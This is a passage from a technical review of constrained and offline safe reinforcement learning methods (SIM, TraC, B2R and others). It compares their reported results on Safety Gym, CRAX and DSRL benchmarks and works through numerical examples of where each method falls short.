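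This can lose a lot of reward. In the safe-or-risky example, the best policy under the average budget earns 5.5. SIM labels every risky trajectory as bad, and an agent that avoids them all earns 1.

The thresholds can also keep the good set empty. If the initial policy is the 50:50 one and $R_G$ is its average return of 5.5, the safe trajectory's return is too low to count as good and the risky trajectory's cost is too high, so the agent can learn only from trajectories it should avoid.

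The stricter rule is useful for policy B, which meets the budget on average. SIM would label as bad the 10% of policy B's trajectories that cost 110. Filtering these out would leave a policy that always costs 10, provided that the agent's own choices cause the costly trajectories and the policy can tell when to choose differently.

In practice, training won't remove every bad trajectory, so the result can be looser than a strict limit on each trajectory's cost. PPO-Lagrangian measures the average cost and updates its Lagrange multiplier to steer that average towards the budget. SIM has no such step, so its final average cost could be well below the budget or above it.

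Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that SIM depends on good trajectories that its initial policy generates, so it won't work if a strict budget makes such trajectories hard to produce. If one trajectory in a thousand qualifies, a batch of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing one. A looser budget for the initial policy makes high returns easier to reach, but the agent still has to find some trajectories that meet the final budget.

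## How do these methods compare when the cost is known?

SIM has no step that steers its average cost towards the budget, and it can imitate only good trajectories that its own policy happens to produce. A simulator gives the true cost of every step, so researchers can test how much these weaknesses matter by comparing SIM directly with methods that penalize cost or limit each policy update. Hoang and colleagues found that SIM earned the highest return within budget on all six of their main tasks. A later study from the same laboratory found a much smaller gap between SIM and PPO-Lagrangian. Choices such as the budget and the number of runs can change which method ranks first.

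### What the tasks count as a cost

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. The example in the first section used the Point robot on the Goal task. The Car robot has to coordinate two separately driven wheels even to go straight, and Doggo walks on four legs. In the Button task, the robot presses whichever button lights up, and in Push, it moves a box into a target circle.

Each task has a level without dangers and two levels with them. Ray and colleagues set up the first of these two levels as follows:

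| Task | What has a cost | Obstacle without a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | hazards | one fragile vase |
| Button | hazards, moving objects called gremlins, wrong buttons | none |
| Push | hazards | one fixed pillar |

The second level has more of these dangers, and hitting a vase or pillar also has a cost there. At both levels, the cost of a step is at most 1, so hitting a gremlin while standing in a hazard has the same cost as doing only one of them, and a hard collision has no higher cost than a light touch.

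*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the successor to Safety Gym that most recent studies use. It also has a Circle task, with a cost of 1 for each step outside two boundary lines, and velocity tasks, with a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Hoang and colleagues consider the velocity tasks fairly easy because these tasks have no obstacles or random layouts, and high returns don't depend only on speed.

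Tasks with the same name can differ between studies. Hoang and colleagues removed the moving obstacles from Car Button and the pillar from Car Push to make these tasks easier. The version of Point Goal in *CRAX* has more goals and denser hazards inside a walled arena, so its scores aren't comparable with those from Safety-Gymnasium.

### SIM on six tasks

Hoang and colleagues tested SIM on Goal, Button and Push with the Point and Car robots, using a budget of 18 and six random seeds per experiment. SIM started from a PPO-Lagrangian policy with a budget of 28. They compared SIM with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS, CUP and unconstrained PPO. The code for CPO, FOCOPS and CUP came from the OmniSafe library. *OmniSafe* (2023), which describes the library, points to published training curves that other researchers can use to check their own runs.

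SIM had the best result on every task, and PPO-Lagrangian came second overall. Unconstrained PPO usually earned higher returns than SIM but went far over the cost budget. Hoang and colleagues report training curves but no table of final returns and costs, so the size of SIM's lead is hard to state exactly. SIM also did well in additional tests on Circle and velocity tasks.

The two Push tasks are unusual because SIM earned about as much as unconstrained PPO there, or more. A constraint can't raise the best possible return, so wherever SIM earned more, PPO had stopped short of the best policy. SIM's advantage there must come at least partly from learning the task better. Hoang and colleagues found further support for this when they removed the cost and set $R_G$ to 11 for Point Push and 8 for Car Push. SIM still improved a policy trained with PPO. As in the earlier work on self-imitation,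 repeating rare successes can help an agent explore, with or without a budget.

Ordinary training settings can make just as much difference on this kind of task. In *CRAX*'s version of Point Push, narrowing PPO's clipping range ε from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them from behind FOCOPS to ahead of it. A comparison on Push may therefore reflect how well PPO was tuned as much as how well each method handles cost.

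### Did SIM get more training?

SIM's starting policy needs its own training. Hoang and colleagues tested starting policies trained for 10, 20 and 30 million steps, while Ray and colleagues had trained their Point and Car agents for 10 million steps in total. Hoang and colleagues don't state in the text how many steps the baselines were trained for, or whether SIM's curves include the starting policy's steps. If they don't, SIM may have had up to 30 million more training steps than the baselines.

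Those steps make a large difference. The table shows each starting policy's average return and the return a trajectory needed to count as good.

| Steps before SIM starts | Car Button: return | Car Button: $R_G$ | Car Push: return | Car Push: $R_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5.3 | 7 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 20 million | 8.9 | 9 | 5.1 | 5 |
| 30 million | 14.4 | 15 | 6.9 | 8 |

The starting policy's return on Car Button rose by a factor of 2.7 between 10 and 30 million training steps. SIM had a lower return when it started from the two weaker policies than from the strongest one, but it still beat the PPO-Lagrangian baseline, so it doesn't need a fully trained starting policy. The comparison may still have been unfair, because even the weakest starting policy had already been trained for 10 million steps before SIM's own training began.

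A better control would train PPO-Lagrangian for as many steps as SIM and its starting policy together, first with a budget of 28 and then with 18. This would show how much of the gain comes from the two-stage schedule and how much from imitation. *CRAX* reports a similar experiment with other methods on its hardest tasks. Agents trained with unconstrained PPO for the first half of a fixed number of steps and with a constrained method for the second half. On Point Goal, this didn't improve on training with the constraint from the start. It helped on a task where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards, but on a task with a robot arm, every method except FOCOPS then exceeded the budget.

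A poor starting policy can also hold SIM back, as in the one run of six on Point Push that needed a moving $R_G$. With only one failure in six runs, the true failure rate could be below 1% or above 60%. In a separate test, Hoang and colleagues started SIM with between 5 and 500 good trajectories, and larger numbers tended to give better results.

### Good data, bad data and simpler versions

Hoang and colleagues also tested whether SIM needs both good and bad trajectories. On two tasks, the full method did clearly better than a version that used only good trajectories and one that used only bad ones.

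However, the test with only good trajectories may not be informative. SIM's classifier learns to separate bad data from a mixture of good data and the agent's own data. Hoang and colleagues say they simply removed the bad part of the classifier's objective. If this is literally what they did, only one class remains, so the classifier can give every action the same score and the agent receives no useful reward. This version would fail even if good trajectories alone were enough to learn from. Removing the good part doesn't have this problem, because the classifier can still distinguish bad data from the agent's data.

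Versions based on GAIL provide a better test, since GAIL can learn to distinguish good trajectories from the agent's. Hoang and colleagues tried GAIL with good data, with bad data, and with both kinds using two discriminators. SIM beat all three and trained more steadily. But SIM and GAIL also differ in how they train the classifier and the policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of bad data.

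On two tasks, behaviour cloning on good trajectories produced the highest return of the methods compared but exceeded the budget, even though every trajectory it copied was within budget. Cloning with both good and bad trajectories gave either low returns or unsafe policies.

The random layouts may explain part of this. Suppose a policy with an average cost of 28 has some trajectories below 18 because the hazards happened to be out of the way. Copying its actions in those episodes teaches the agent much the same behaviour, and on an average layout the cost may again be close to 28. The robot that sometimes slips on a shortcut poses the same difficulty. Cloning errors that build up over an episode could add to the problem. SIM's theoretical guarantees apply only to cloning, but in these tests cloning with both kinds of data didn't reliably keep the agent within budget.

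### The CVaR test

Hoang and colleagues used α = 0.5 for the CVaR test, so the constraint limited the average cost of the worst half of trajectories. This is a mild requirement. Policy B has a CVaR of 110 at α = 0.1 but only 30 at α = 0.5, because most trajectories in its worst half cost 10.

SIM's version of the constraint only lowers the budget for each good trajectory, by 0.8 standard deviations, so the experiment can't show that it controls the tail better than ordinary SIM with a tighter budget. Hoang and colleagues also report average cost and return, but not the CVaR of the final policies.

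In a comparison on two tasks, WCSAC, the CVaR method based on soft actor-critic, performed poorly on both. PPO with a CVaR constraint did very well, with higher returns and lower costs than PPO-Lagrangian. SIM had a higher return than PPO with the CVaR constraint, at about the same average cost.

Much of SIM's lead over WCSAC can't come from imitation, because the PPO version also beat WCSAC without imitating anything. The PPO version may have done better because it uses a different base algorithm, but the two programs may also differ in other ways, such as tuning. Comparing SIM with the PPO version best isolates the effect of imitation, though SIM also had the benefit of its starting policy.

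Other results suggest that soft actor-critic isn't generally worse than PPO. *CRAX* compared Lagrangian versions of the two on four tasks, with 500 million steps for each. The soft actor-critic version stayed within a cost budget of 25 on all four. It earned a reward of 4,988 on a task where a humanoid has to move under a low ceiling, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian earned more on Point Goal and on a running task, but the soft actor-critic version's costs on those tasks were far below the budget, at 5.4 and 0.4. On Tetteh and Fleming's goal task, after far less training, soft actor-critic earned more than twice as much as PPO, although both exceeded the budget. WCSAC's poor result may therefore come from its settings or the amount of training.

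### A closer contest in a later study

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) compared SIM with PPO-Lagrangian on 11 tasks. They mainly studied how to learn an unknown cost function, and they ran these two methods with the true cost to see how well an agent could do at best. They therefore report only the best of six runs for each method.

For the first seven tasks, which have a budget of zero, the table shows the percentage of steps that violate the constraint. Chirra and colleagues treat rates below 1% as equally safe. For the other four tasks, which have a positive budget, the table shows the trajectory cost. Bold results have a violation rate above 1% or a cost over budget.

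| Task | Budget | PPO-Lagrangian: return / cost | SIM: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0 | 45.3 / 0.40% | 46.1 / 0.43% |
| Car Circle | 0 | 14.3 / 0.84% | 15.2 / **5.4%** |
| Biased Pendulum | 0 | 717 / 0% | 983 / 0.1% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 0 | 22.6 / **3.91%** | 21.1 / 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,787 / 0.42% | 2,498 / 0.06% |
| Hopper | 0 | 1,705 / 0.19% | 1,555 / 0.02% |
| Walker2d | 0 | 2,947 / 0.16% | 2,925 / 0% |
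| Point Goal | 40 | 26.2 / 34.2 | 26.1 / 31.8 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 27.4 / **41.7** | 26.4 / 35.4 |
| Point Push | 35 | 6.0 / 26.1 | 10.8 / 27.0 |
| Car Push | 35 | 3.1 / 20.5 | 2.7 / 21.0 |

SIM had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on only four tasks: Point Circle, Car Circle, Biased Pendulum and Point Push. If safe policies are always ranked above unsafe ones, SIM loses Car Circle but gains Blocked Swimmer and Car Goal, so it wins five tasks and PPO-Lagrangian wins six. Several of these results are close to a tie. SIM's largest leads were 81% on Point Push and 37% on Biased Pendulum, while PPO-Lagrangian's largest lead when both policies were safe was about 15%, on Car Push.

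This result falls far short of first place on every task. Pradeep Varakantham of Singapore Management University co-wrote both papers, so a poor copy of SIM is unlikely to explain it. Because the papers share a laboratory, neither is an independent test of SIM.

Four of the tasks also appear in the original six, but with budgets of 35 or 40 instead of 18. A loose budget may make it harder for one method to beat another. On Point Goal, for example, both methods earned about 26 while staying well under the budget of 40. SIM's starting policy and return thresholds may also have differed.

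Reporting only the best run also distorts the comparison by favouring methods with variable results. If returns follow a bell curve, the best of six runs is on average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. A method with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 would then have a best run of about 11.3, while one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 would have a best run of about 13.1 and look better despite its lower mean. The table therefore shows what each method can achieve in a lucky run, but a designer who can do only one run needs to know the average.

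### Rankings from independent benchmarks

*CRAX* is a useful check because it is recent and doesn't promote a new algorithm. It simulates many robots at once on a graphics card, which makes long training and repeated runs practical. *CRAX* trained agents for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with a budget of 25 and ten runs per setting, and tested each final policy over 128 episodes. The benchmark doesn't include SIM, CPO or CUP, so it can't confirm SIM's results, but it shows how PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS compare with other methods.

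A win in the table means the highest return among policies within budget, and there were 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

| Method | Wins | Share of tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| Unconstrained PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with a PID price | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed price | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté PPO | 1 | 25% |

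P3O penalizes the agent when it exceeds the budget. CRPO improves the return when the estimated cost is within budget and lowers the cost when it isn't, without using a Lagrange multiplier. P3O had the most wins but was over budget on more than a quarter of the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget most reliably, but usually had a lower return. Based on this table, a designer who cares most about the budget would choose PPO-Lagrangian, and one who can check a policy before using it might prefer P3O or FOCOPS.

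The results also depended on the kind of task. FOCOPS was strongest at navigation and reaching, and weakest when a robot had to walk forward under a constraint. On two of the easiest-level tasks, even unconstrained PPO ended within budget, so differences between methods there were unrelated to cost. All of these agents read positions and distances from sensors. When agents learned from camera images instead, every method tested earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the budget.

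CPO's ranking varies even more between studies. Achiam and colleagues found that it controlled cost better than a penalty-based method. On Ray and colleagues' 18 tasks, CPO earned 78% of unconstrained PPO's return but had 59% of its excess cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 33% of the return and had 2% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues left out the learned estimate of nearby danger that gave the original CPO its safety margin, which may explain part of the difference. In Tetteh and Fleming's study, however, only CPO met the average budget.

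### How the evaluation changes the ranking

The budget can change which method looks best, as in Spoor and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and PID updates to the Lagrange multiplier. *CRAX* varied the budget only for PPO-Lagrangian. Lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased the return. A slightly overcautious method may therefore lose much more return under a tight budget than under a loose one. SIM's results at budgets of 18, 35 and 40 come from different studies, so they can't show how its ranking depends on the budget.

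The number of runs also matters. *CRAX* measured its effect by repeating its easiest tasks with 20 seeds. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval averaged about ±90% of the mean. It narrowed to ±40% with three runs and ±22% with five, then narrowed slowly. With ten runs, it was about ±5% on Point Goal but still about ±30% on Point Push.

A few runs can also agree by chance. On Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to be similar. Ray and colleagues used three runs, so small differences in their results mean little. Hoang and colleagues used six, but the shading around their curves shows one standard error. A 95% confidence interval from six runs is about 2.6 times as wide as that shading, so two curves whose shaded bands don't overlap may still be too close to tell apart.

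Most comparisons are based on the final policy, but an agent that learns on a real robot can do damage long before training ends. OpenAI released Safety Gym to measure progress towards agents that respect constraints during training. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000 steps per episode, a budget of 25 per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

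*CRAX* instead uses the average amount by which cost exceeds the budget during training, as a fraction of the budget. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the budget is 25, and an agent's cost is 100 in the first tenth of its training and 15 after that. Its average cost is 23.5, so its cost rate of 0.0235 is acceptable. But its average excess is 7.5, or 30% of the budget, because later episodes under the budget don't offset the early violations. *CRAX* also calculates this excess from separate test episodes, whereas the cost rate includes everything the agent did while learning.

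P3O looks worse when violations during training are counted. *CRAX* compared four methods on this measure at the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average but exceeded the cost budget by the most on every task except Point Circle. The PID Lagrangian method exceeded the budget by less than the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either went over. On a task where a humanoid must keep to a speed limit, all four methods ended within budget, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout training.

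SIM would also look worse if the comparison included its starting policy. That policy trains with a budget of 28, so even if it meets this budget exactly, it exceeds the final budget of 18 by an average of 10 per episode. This is a 56% excess on *CRAX*'s measure, and it lasts for the whole first stage, before SIM's first update.

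## Can good and bad trajectories be learned from a fixed data set?

Most methods that learn by acting, including SIM, go over budget at some point in training. This is harmless in a simulator, but a half-trained policy could do harm if it drove a real car or ran a factory. The factory's owner may, however, have records of how earlier controllers behaved, including their mistakes. Offline learning trains a policy from such a fixed data set, and the policy doesn't act until training is over. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) applies learning from good and bad trajectories to this setting with a method called TraC.

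### Actions that nobody recorded

An agent that learns from recorded data makes no dangerous trials, but it also can't find out what an untried action does. Suppose the recorded drivers all passed a narrow gap at speeds between 0.2 and 0.6. A cost critic can learn the costs of those speeds, but its estimate for a speed of 1.0 is a guess. If the estimate is too low, an agent that learns by acting will try that speed, hit something and correct the critic, while an offline agent never gets the data to correct it.

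The agent also tends to pick actions whose costs the critic underestimates most, because it looks for low estimated costs. Suppose 20 untried actions all have a true cost of 30, and the critic's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 21, so that action looks safe under a budget of 25.

Offline methods therefore add a second constraint to the CMDP:

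$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le d,\quad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the data and $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from it. The two constraints can conflict. If nearly every recorded trajectory is over budget, a policy that stays close to the data will be over budget too.

Another precaution is to train the critics only on recorded actions. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with an existing method, implicit Q-learning. This method weights its estimate of a state's value towards the best actions recorded in that state, so training never requires estimating the value of an unrecorded action.

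### Thirty-eight recorded tasks

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the benchmark used in most comparisons in this area. It has 38 data sets with over 75,000 trajectories in total. Liu, Guo and colleagues collected the trajectories while training agents with CPO, FOCOPS, several Lagrangian methods and other algorithms under varying cost budgets. They then removed many trajectories with nearly the same return and cost.

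| Simulator | Tasks | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 20, 40, 80 |
| BulletSafetyGym (similar robots, shorter episodes) | 8 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive (driving on three kinds of road in three densities of traffic) | 9 | 10, 20, 40 |

These data are probably kinder than many real records, because some of the recorded agents were already trying to meet a budget.

Researchers test each method at all three budgets with three random seeds and 20 episodes per test. They report a normalised reward, where 0 is the lowest return on record for the task and 1 is the highest, and a normalised cost, which is the trajectory cost divided by the budget. A task counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1.

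This average can hide violations. In Safety-Gymnasium, a policy with a cost of 30 at every budget has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, so the task counts as safe although the policy exceeds the tightest budget by 50%. The score also covers only average cost, so it doesn't measure how costly the worst trajectories are.

### Four earlier approaches

The simplest offline method, which DSRL calls BC-Safe, is to delete every trajectory that exceeds the cost budget and run behavior cloning on the rest. It doesn't need a cost critic, but it copies low-reward trajectories as readily as high-reward ones.

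CPQ is a form of Q-learning that penalises unsafe actions and actions outside the data alike. It depends on accurate cost estimates. On the two Car Button tasks, its cost was about 10 and 13 times the budget, while in MetaDrive its cost was close to zero and its reward was slightly below the lowest on record. Liu, Guo and colleagues trace this inconsistency to errors in the cost critic. Even a small error in estimated cost can push a policy over the budget, whereas a small error in estimated reward rarely matters much.

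COptiDICE works with occupancy measures. It looks for the visits that would earn the most reward within budget and gives each recorded state-action pair a weight,

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\rho^{\pi}(s,a)}{\rho^{data}(s,a)}.$$

If 4% of recorded steps cut across a hazard and the best policy would do so in 1% of steps, those steps each get a weight of 0.25. A policy is then trained to imitate the reweighted data.

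The constrained decision transformer (CDT) learns to predict the recorded action from recent states and actions, plus the return and cost that the trajectory accumulated from that point on. To use it, the designer sets a target return and a target cost, which both shrink as the agent receives rewards and costs. One trained network can therefore serve several cost budgets, which the other three methods can't do. However, the designer has to choose targets that occur together in the data. If no recorded trajectory combined a return of 30 with a cost of 10, the actions the network predicts for those targets are also guesses.

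### How TraC turns labels into a policy

TraC has no critic and no Lagrange multiplier, and its policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Training goes as follows:

1. The policy learns to clone the whole data set, safe or not. A frozen copy of it becomes the reference policy $\pi_{ref}$.
2. The algorithm separates the trajectories within budget from those over budget, and ranks the ones within budget by return.
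3. The top $x$% of the ranking are good. Every trajectory over budget is bad, and so are the bottom $y$% of the ranking.
4. Each trajectory gets a weight between δ and 1.
5. The policy trains as a classifier that has to give good trajectories high scores and bad ones low scores.

The percentages $x$ and $y$ differ between simulators. In BulletSafetyGym, $x$ is 50 and $y$ is 0, so the bottom half of the ranking is unused. In MetaDrive, $x$ is 25 and $y$ is 0. In Safety-Gymnasium, both are 50, so every trajectory within budget is either good or bad.

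The weight of a good trajectory rises with its return:

$$w_\tau=\delta+(1-\delta)\,\frac{R(\tau)-R_{min}}{R_{max}-R_{min}}.$$

Gong and colleagues give δ as 0.5 in their description of the method but used 0.7 in the experiments. If recorded returns range from 0 to 30, a good trajectory with a return of 24 has a weight of 0.94. Among low-return trajectories in the bad set, lower returns get higher weights, so a return of 6 also gives 0.94. Trajectories over budget all have a weight of 1, whether they exceed it by 1 or by 100.

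The score compares the policy with the reference:

$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The score starts at zero because the two policies are the same at first, and it rises as the policy makes the recorded actions more likely than the reference does. With γ = 0.99, the discount factors for a trajectory of several hundred steps add up to nearly 100. If α = 0.1 and the policy makes every action 10% more likely than the reference does, the score is about 0.95, and if it makes every action 10% less likely, the score is about −1.05.

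A sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns the score into a probability that the trajectory is good. The two scores above give 72% and 26%. TraC then minimises the usual loss for a classifier,

$$L=-\lambda_G\sum_{\text{good}}w_\tau\ln\sigma(\psi(\tau))-\lambda_B\sum_{\text{bad}}w_\tau\ln\big(1-\sigma(\psi(\tau))\big).$$

The constants $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_B$ balance the good and bad sets. A setting η fixes the ratio of the sets' total influence, so at η = 0.25 the bad set has four times as much influence as the good one, however many trajectories each contains.

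The sigmoid in TraC serves the same purpose as the bounded function in Hoang and colleagues' cloning objective. The push on a bad trajectory is proportional to $\sigma(\psi)$, which is 0.5 at a score of zero and only 0.05 at a score of −3, so a bad trajectory has little further effect once the policy has clearly moved away from it.

Gong and colleagues argue that cloning loses sequential information because it treats each state-action pair separately, whereas their score covers the whole trajectory. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the score is a sum of separate terms for each step, and the sigmoid only makes the size of the update depend on the total. TraC's policy, like SIM's, also takes only the current state as input, not the running cost.

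TraC often trains on segments, which cover 75% of a trajectory in Safety-Gymnasium and 25% in MetaDrive. If a segment keeps its trajectory's label, many segments in the bad set will contain no costly step, which makes the labels noisier.

### Where the score comes from

The score comes from contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues developed for learning from people's choices between two trajectories. It assumes that people prefer the trajectory with less regret, meaning the one whose actions had the higher total advantage under the best policy $\pi^*$. If the best policy also has to stay close to a reference, its advantage has a simple form:

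$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{ref}(a\mid s)}.$$

The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for the advantage, so nobody has to learn a reward function or a critic first.

Contrastive preference learning needs pairs of trajectories, while TraC has only one label per trajectory, but the two methods are closely related. Under the preference model, the probability of preferring a trajectory with score ψ to one with score zero is $e^{\psi}/(e^{\psi}+1)$, which equals $\sigma(\psi)$. TraC therefore in effect compares every trajectory with an imaginary one that scores zero because the policy and the reference agree on it.

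TraC takes its rule for balancing the two sets from Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains language models on individual answers that people have marked as good or bad. TraC marks trajectories using a cost budget and a ranking by return, so it needs a recorded cost for every trajectory but no human judgement.

### Results on the 38 tasks

Gong and colleagues compared TraC's results with those that DSRL's creators had published for the other methods. The table shows normalised reward / normalised cost, with average costs over budget in bold. The last column gives the number of tasks with an average normalised cost of at most 1.

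| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 0.46 / **3.03** | 0.64 / **3.36** | 0.42 / **2.06** | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / **2.79** | 0.33 / **1.12** | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / **2.65** | 0.55 / **2.55** | 0.58 / **2.77** | 8 |
| CDT | 0.54 / **1.06** | 0.68 / **1.04** | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
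| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 34 |

TraC is the only method here that combines low costs with fairly high rewards in all three simulators. CDT got higher rewards in two of them but exceeded the cost limit on 17 of the 38 tasks. Two of those 17 also raise its average reward in MetaDrive considerably, which is 0.42 overall but 0.29 over the seven tasks where it stayed within the limit.

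TraC's lead over BC-Safe is larger in MetaDrive than in Safety-Gymnasium. In MetaDrive, TraC earned almost three times as much reward at about the same cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, each method was safe on 17 of 21 tasks, and TraC earned 0.06 more reward but used more of the cost budget. On the easier Point Goal task, for example, the rewards were 0.44 and 0.43, each with a spread of more than 0.1. TraC was unsafe on the two Car Circle tasks and two velocity tasks. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, its cost was 2.5 times the budget, while CDT earned slightly more reward at almost no cost.

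Unlike BC-Safe, TraC copies only the trajectories with the highest returns and also avoids the bad ones. Cloning just the top quarter of safe trajectories in MetaDrive would have shown how much of TraC's gain comes from the selection alone. In the closest test, Gong and colleagues ran TraC without the bad set on three tasks. It earned high rewards at fairly low cost, and adding the bad set improved the results further. With only the bad set, the agent earned very little and far exceeded the cost budget in one task. The selection may therefore explain much of the gain.

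Other evidence favours selecting whole trajectories. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) compares this with weighting each recorded step separately, using exact safety labels to rule out labelling errors. Cloning the truly safe trajectories met the budget on eight of nine tasks. Reweighting single steps didn't make whole trajectories safe, even when the weights came from exact values.

### How much depends on the reference policy

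On the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, leaving out the cloning stage reduced TraC's average reward from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised its normalised cost from 0.52 to 2.71. Gong and colleagues conclude that a pretrained reference is crucial.

A likely reason is that an untrained reference makes the classifier's task too easy. The policies in these experiments output a single action, and its squared distance from the recorded action replaces the log probability. The score therefore measures how much closer the policy comes to the recorded actions than the reference does. If the reference is far from those actions, a policy can score high while still being far from them too. With α = 0.2 and an episode of 200 steps, reducing the squared distance by 0.2 at every step gives a score of about 3.5. The classifier then assigns a 97% probability to the trajectory being good, and learning from that trajectory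 nearly stops.

In another test, Gong and colleagues replaced the reference with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. The average reward stayed at 0.61 and the average cost rose to 0.99. Almost all of the increase came from Ant Circle, where the cost rose from 0.98 to 4.73. The average cost across the other seven tasks was the same with either reference. The pretrained network may therefore matter more as a starting point than as the reference in the score.

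TraC was much less sensitive to its other settings. Changing δ from 0 to 1 made little difference on three tasks. Raising η from 0.25 to 2 tended to lower the reward. Gong and colleagues say this is because a higher η gives good trajectories less weight, but in their formula a higher η gives them more weight, so either the formula or the explanation is the wrong way round.

### Newer methods tested against TraC

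Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improved on the transformer approach with a method called B2R. They argue that CDT treats return and cost alike, although the return is a target and the cost budget is a limit. When a designer enters a cost of 40, CDT imitates trajectories that cost about 40, which may be rare in the data.

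B2R deletes every trajectory over budget. In each trajectory that is left, it shifts the remaining cost at every step by the same amount, so that the trajectory starts with the full budget. If the budget is 40 and a trajectory cost 12, B2R adds 28 at every step, so the remaining cost runs from 40 down to 28 instead of from 12 down to 0. The network then learns to associate a budget of 40 with any safe behaviour, not just behaviour that uses up the budget.

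B2R was safe on 35 of the 38 tasks, one more than TraC. In Safety-Gymnasium its average reward was 0.42 and its cost 0.73, compared with 0.40 and 0.92 for TraC. Most of the difference in cost comes from the two velocity tasks where TraC failed. B2R kept both within budget, and its reward on each was almost as high as TraC's. However, it failed on the two Car Circle tasks. Su and colleagues' figures for TraC in Safety-Gymnasium match those Gong and colleagues published, so they aren't an independent check.

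The safety theorem for B2R needs some caution, because its assumptions allow a higher average cost than its stated bound. It assumes that the agent's implicit cost predictions are nearly right at every step, and that the agent's planned cost is below the budget by at least half of a margin δ. With a budget of 40 and a margin of 20, the planned cost could be as high as 30. The average cost could then also be 30, even with perfect predictions, but the theorem's upper bound is 20.

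*DexDICE* also includes a comparison with TraC on data with no reward or cost labels. TraC had to run on estimated labels, so the comparison doesn't test the method as Gong and colleagues designed it.

### When good trajectories are only lucky

TraC, B2R and BC-Safe all judge a trajectory by how it turned out. This is a problem if chance decides the cost, like the shortcut on which a robot sometimes slips. Suppose an agent has one decision to make. A gamble earns 10 and costs either 0 or 60 with equal probability, and a safe action earns 6 at no cost. The budget is 18, and a good trajectory needs a return of at least 8. The data contain 100 trajectories of each kind:

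| Trajectory | Number | Return | Cost | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lucky gamble | 50 | 10 | 0 | good |
| unlucky gamble | 50 | 10 | 60 | bad |
| safe action | 100 | 6 | 0 | neither, or bad |

Only lucky gambles count as good trajectories, and each of them has zero cost. An agent that copies them always gambles, but it can't copy the luck, so its average cost is 30.

Whether the bad trajectories correct this depends on the labels. The table shows what different methods would learn if training worked perfectly. The TraC rows use η = 0.25 and α = 0.2, as in BulletSafetyGym, with labels from the fixed threshold of 8 instead of a ranking.

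| Method | Chance of gambling | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy under the average budget | 60% | 8.4 | 18 |
| Cloning good trajectories | 100% | 10 | 30 |
| Cloning all trajectories within budget | 33% | 7.3 | 10 |
| TraC, safe action in neither set | about 0% | 6 | about 0 |
| TraC, safe action labelled bad | 100% | 10 | 30 |

When the safe action is in neither set, TraC avoids the gamble because it appears equally often in the good and bad sets, and the bad set counts four times as much. When low-return trajectories are also labeled bad, the safe action appears only in the bad set, while half of the gambles are in the good set, so TraC always takes the gamble.

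The size of the cost does not affect either answer. If an unlucky gamble cost 19 instead of 60, gambling every time would cost 9.5 on average, well within budget, but the labels and the resulting policies would stay the same. But the balance between the sets has a large effect. If the safe action were in neither set, η = 1 would leave the chance of gambling at 50%, as in the data, and η = 2 would raise it to 100%.

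Cloning every trajectory within budget does better here because it keeps the safe actions, but it would also fail if the recorded agents had gambled more often. With 90 gambles and 10 safe actions, 45 of the 55 trajectories within budget would be lucky gambles, and a policy cloned from all 55 would have an average cost of about 25.

More data wouldn't help any of these methods, since half of the gambles would still be lucky. SIM is partly protected because it keeps acting. If it copies the gamble, half of its new trajectories cost 60 and go into the bad set. With an offline agent, the problem shows up only after it is deployed.

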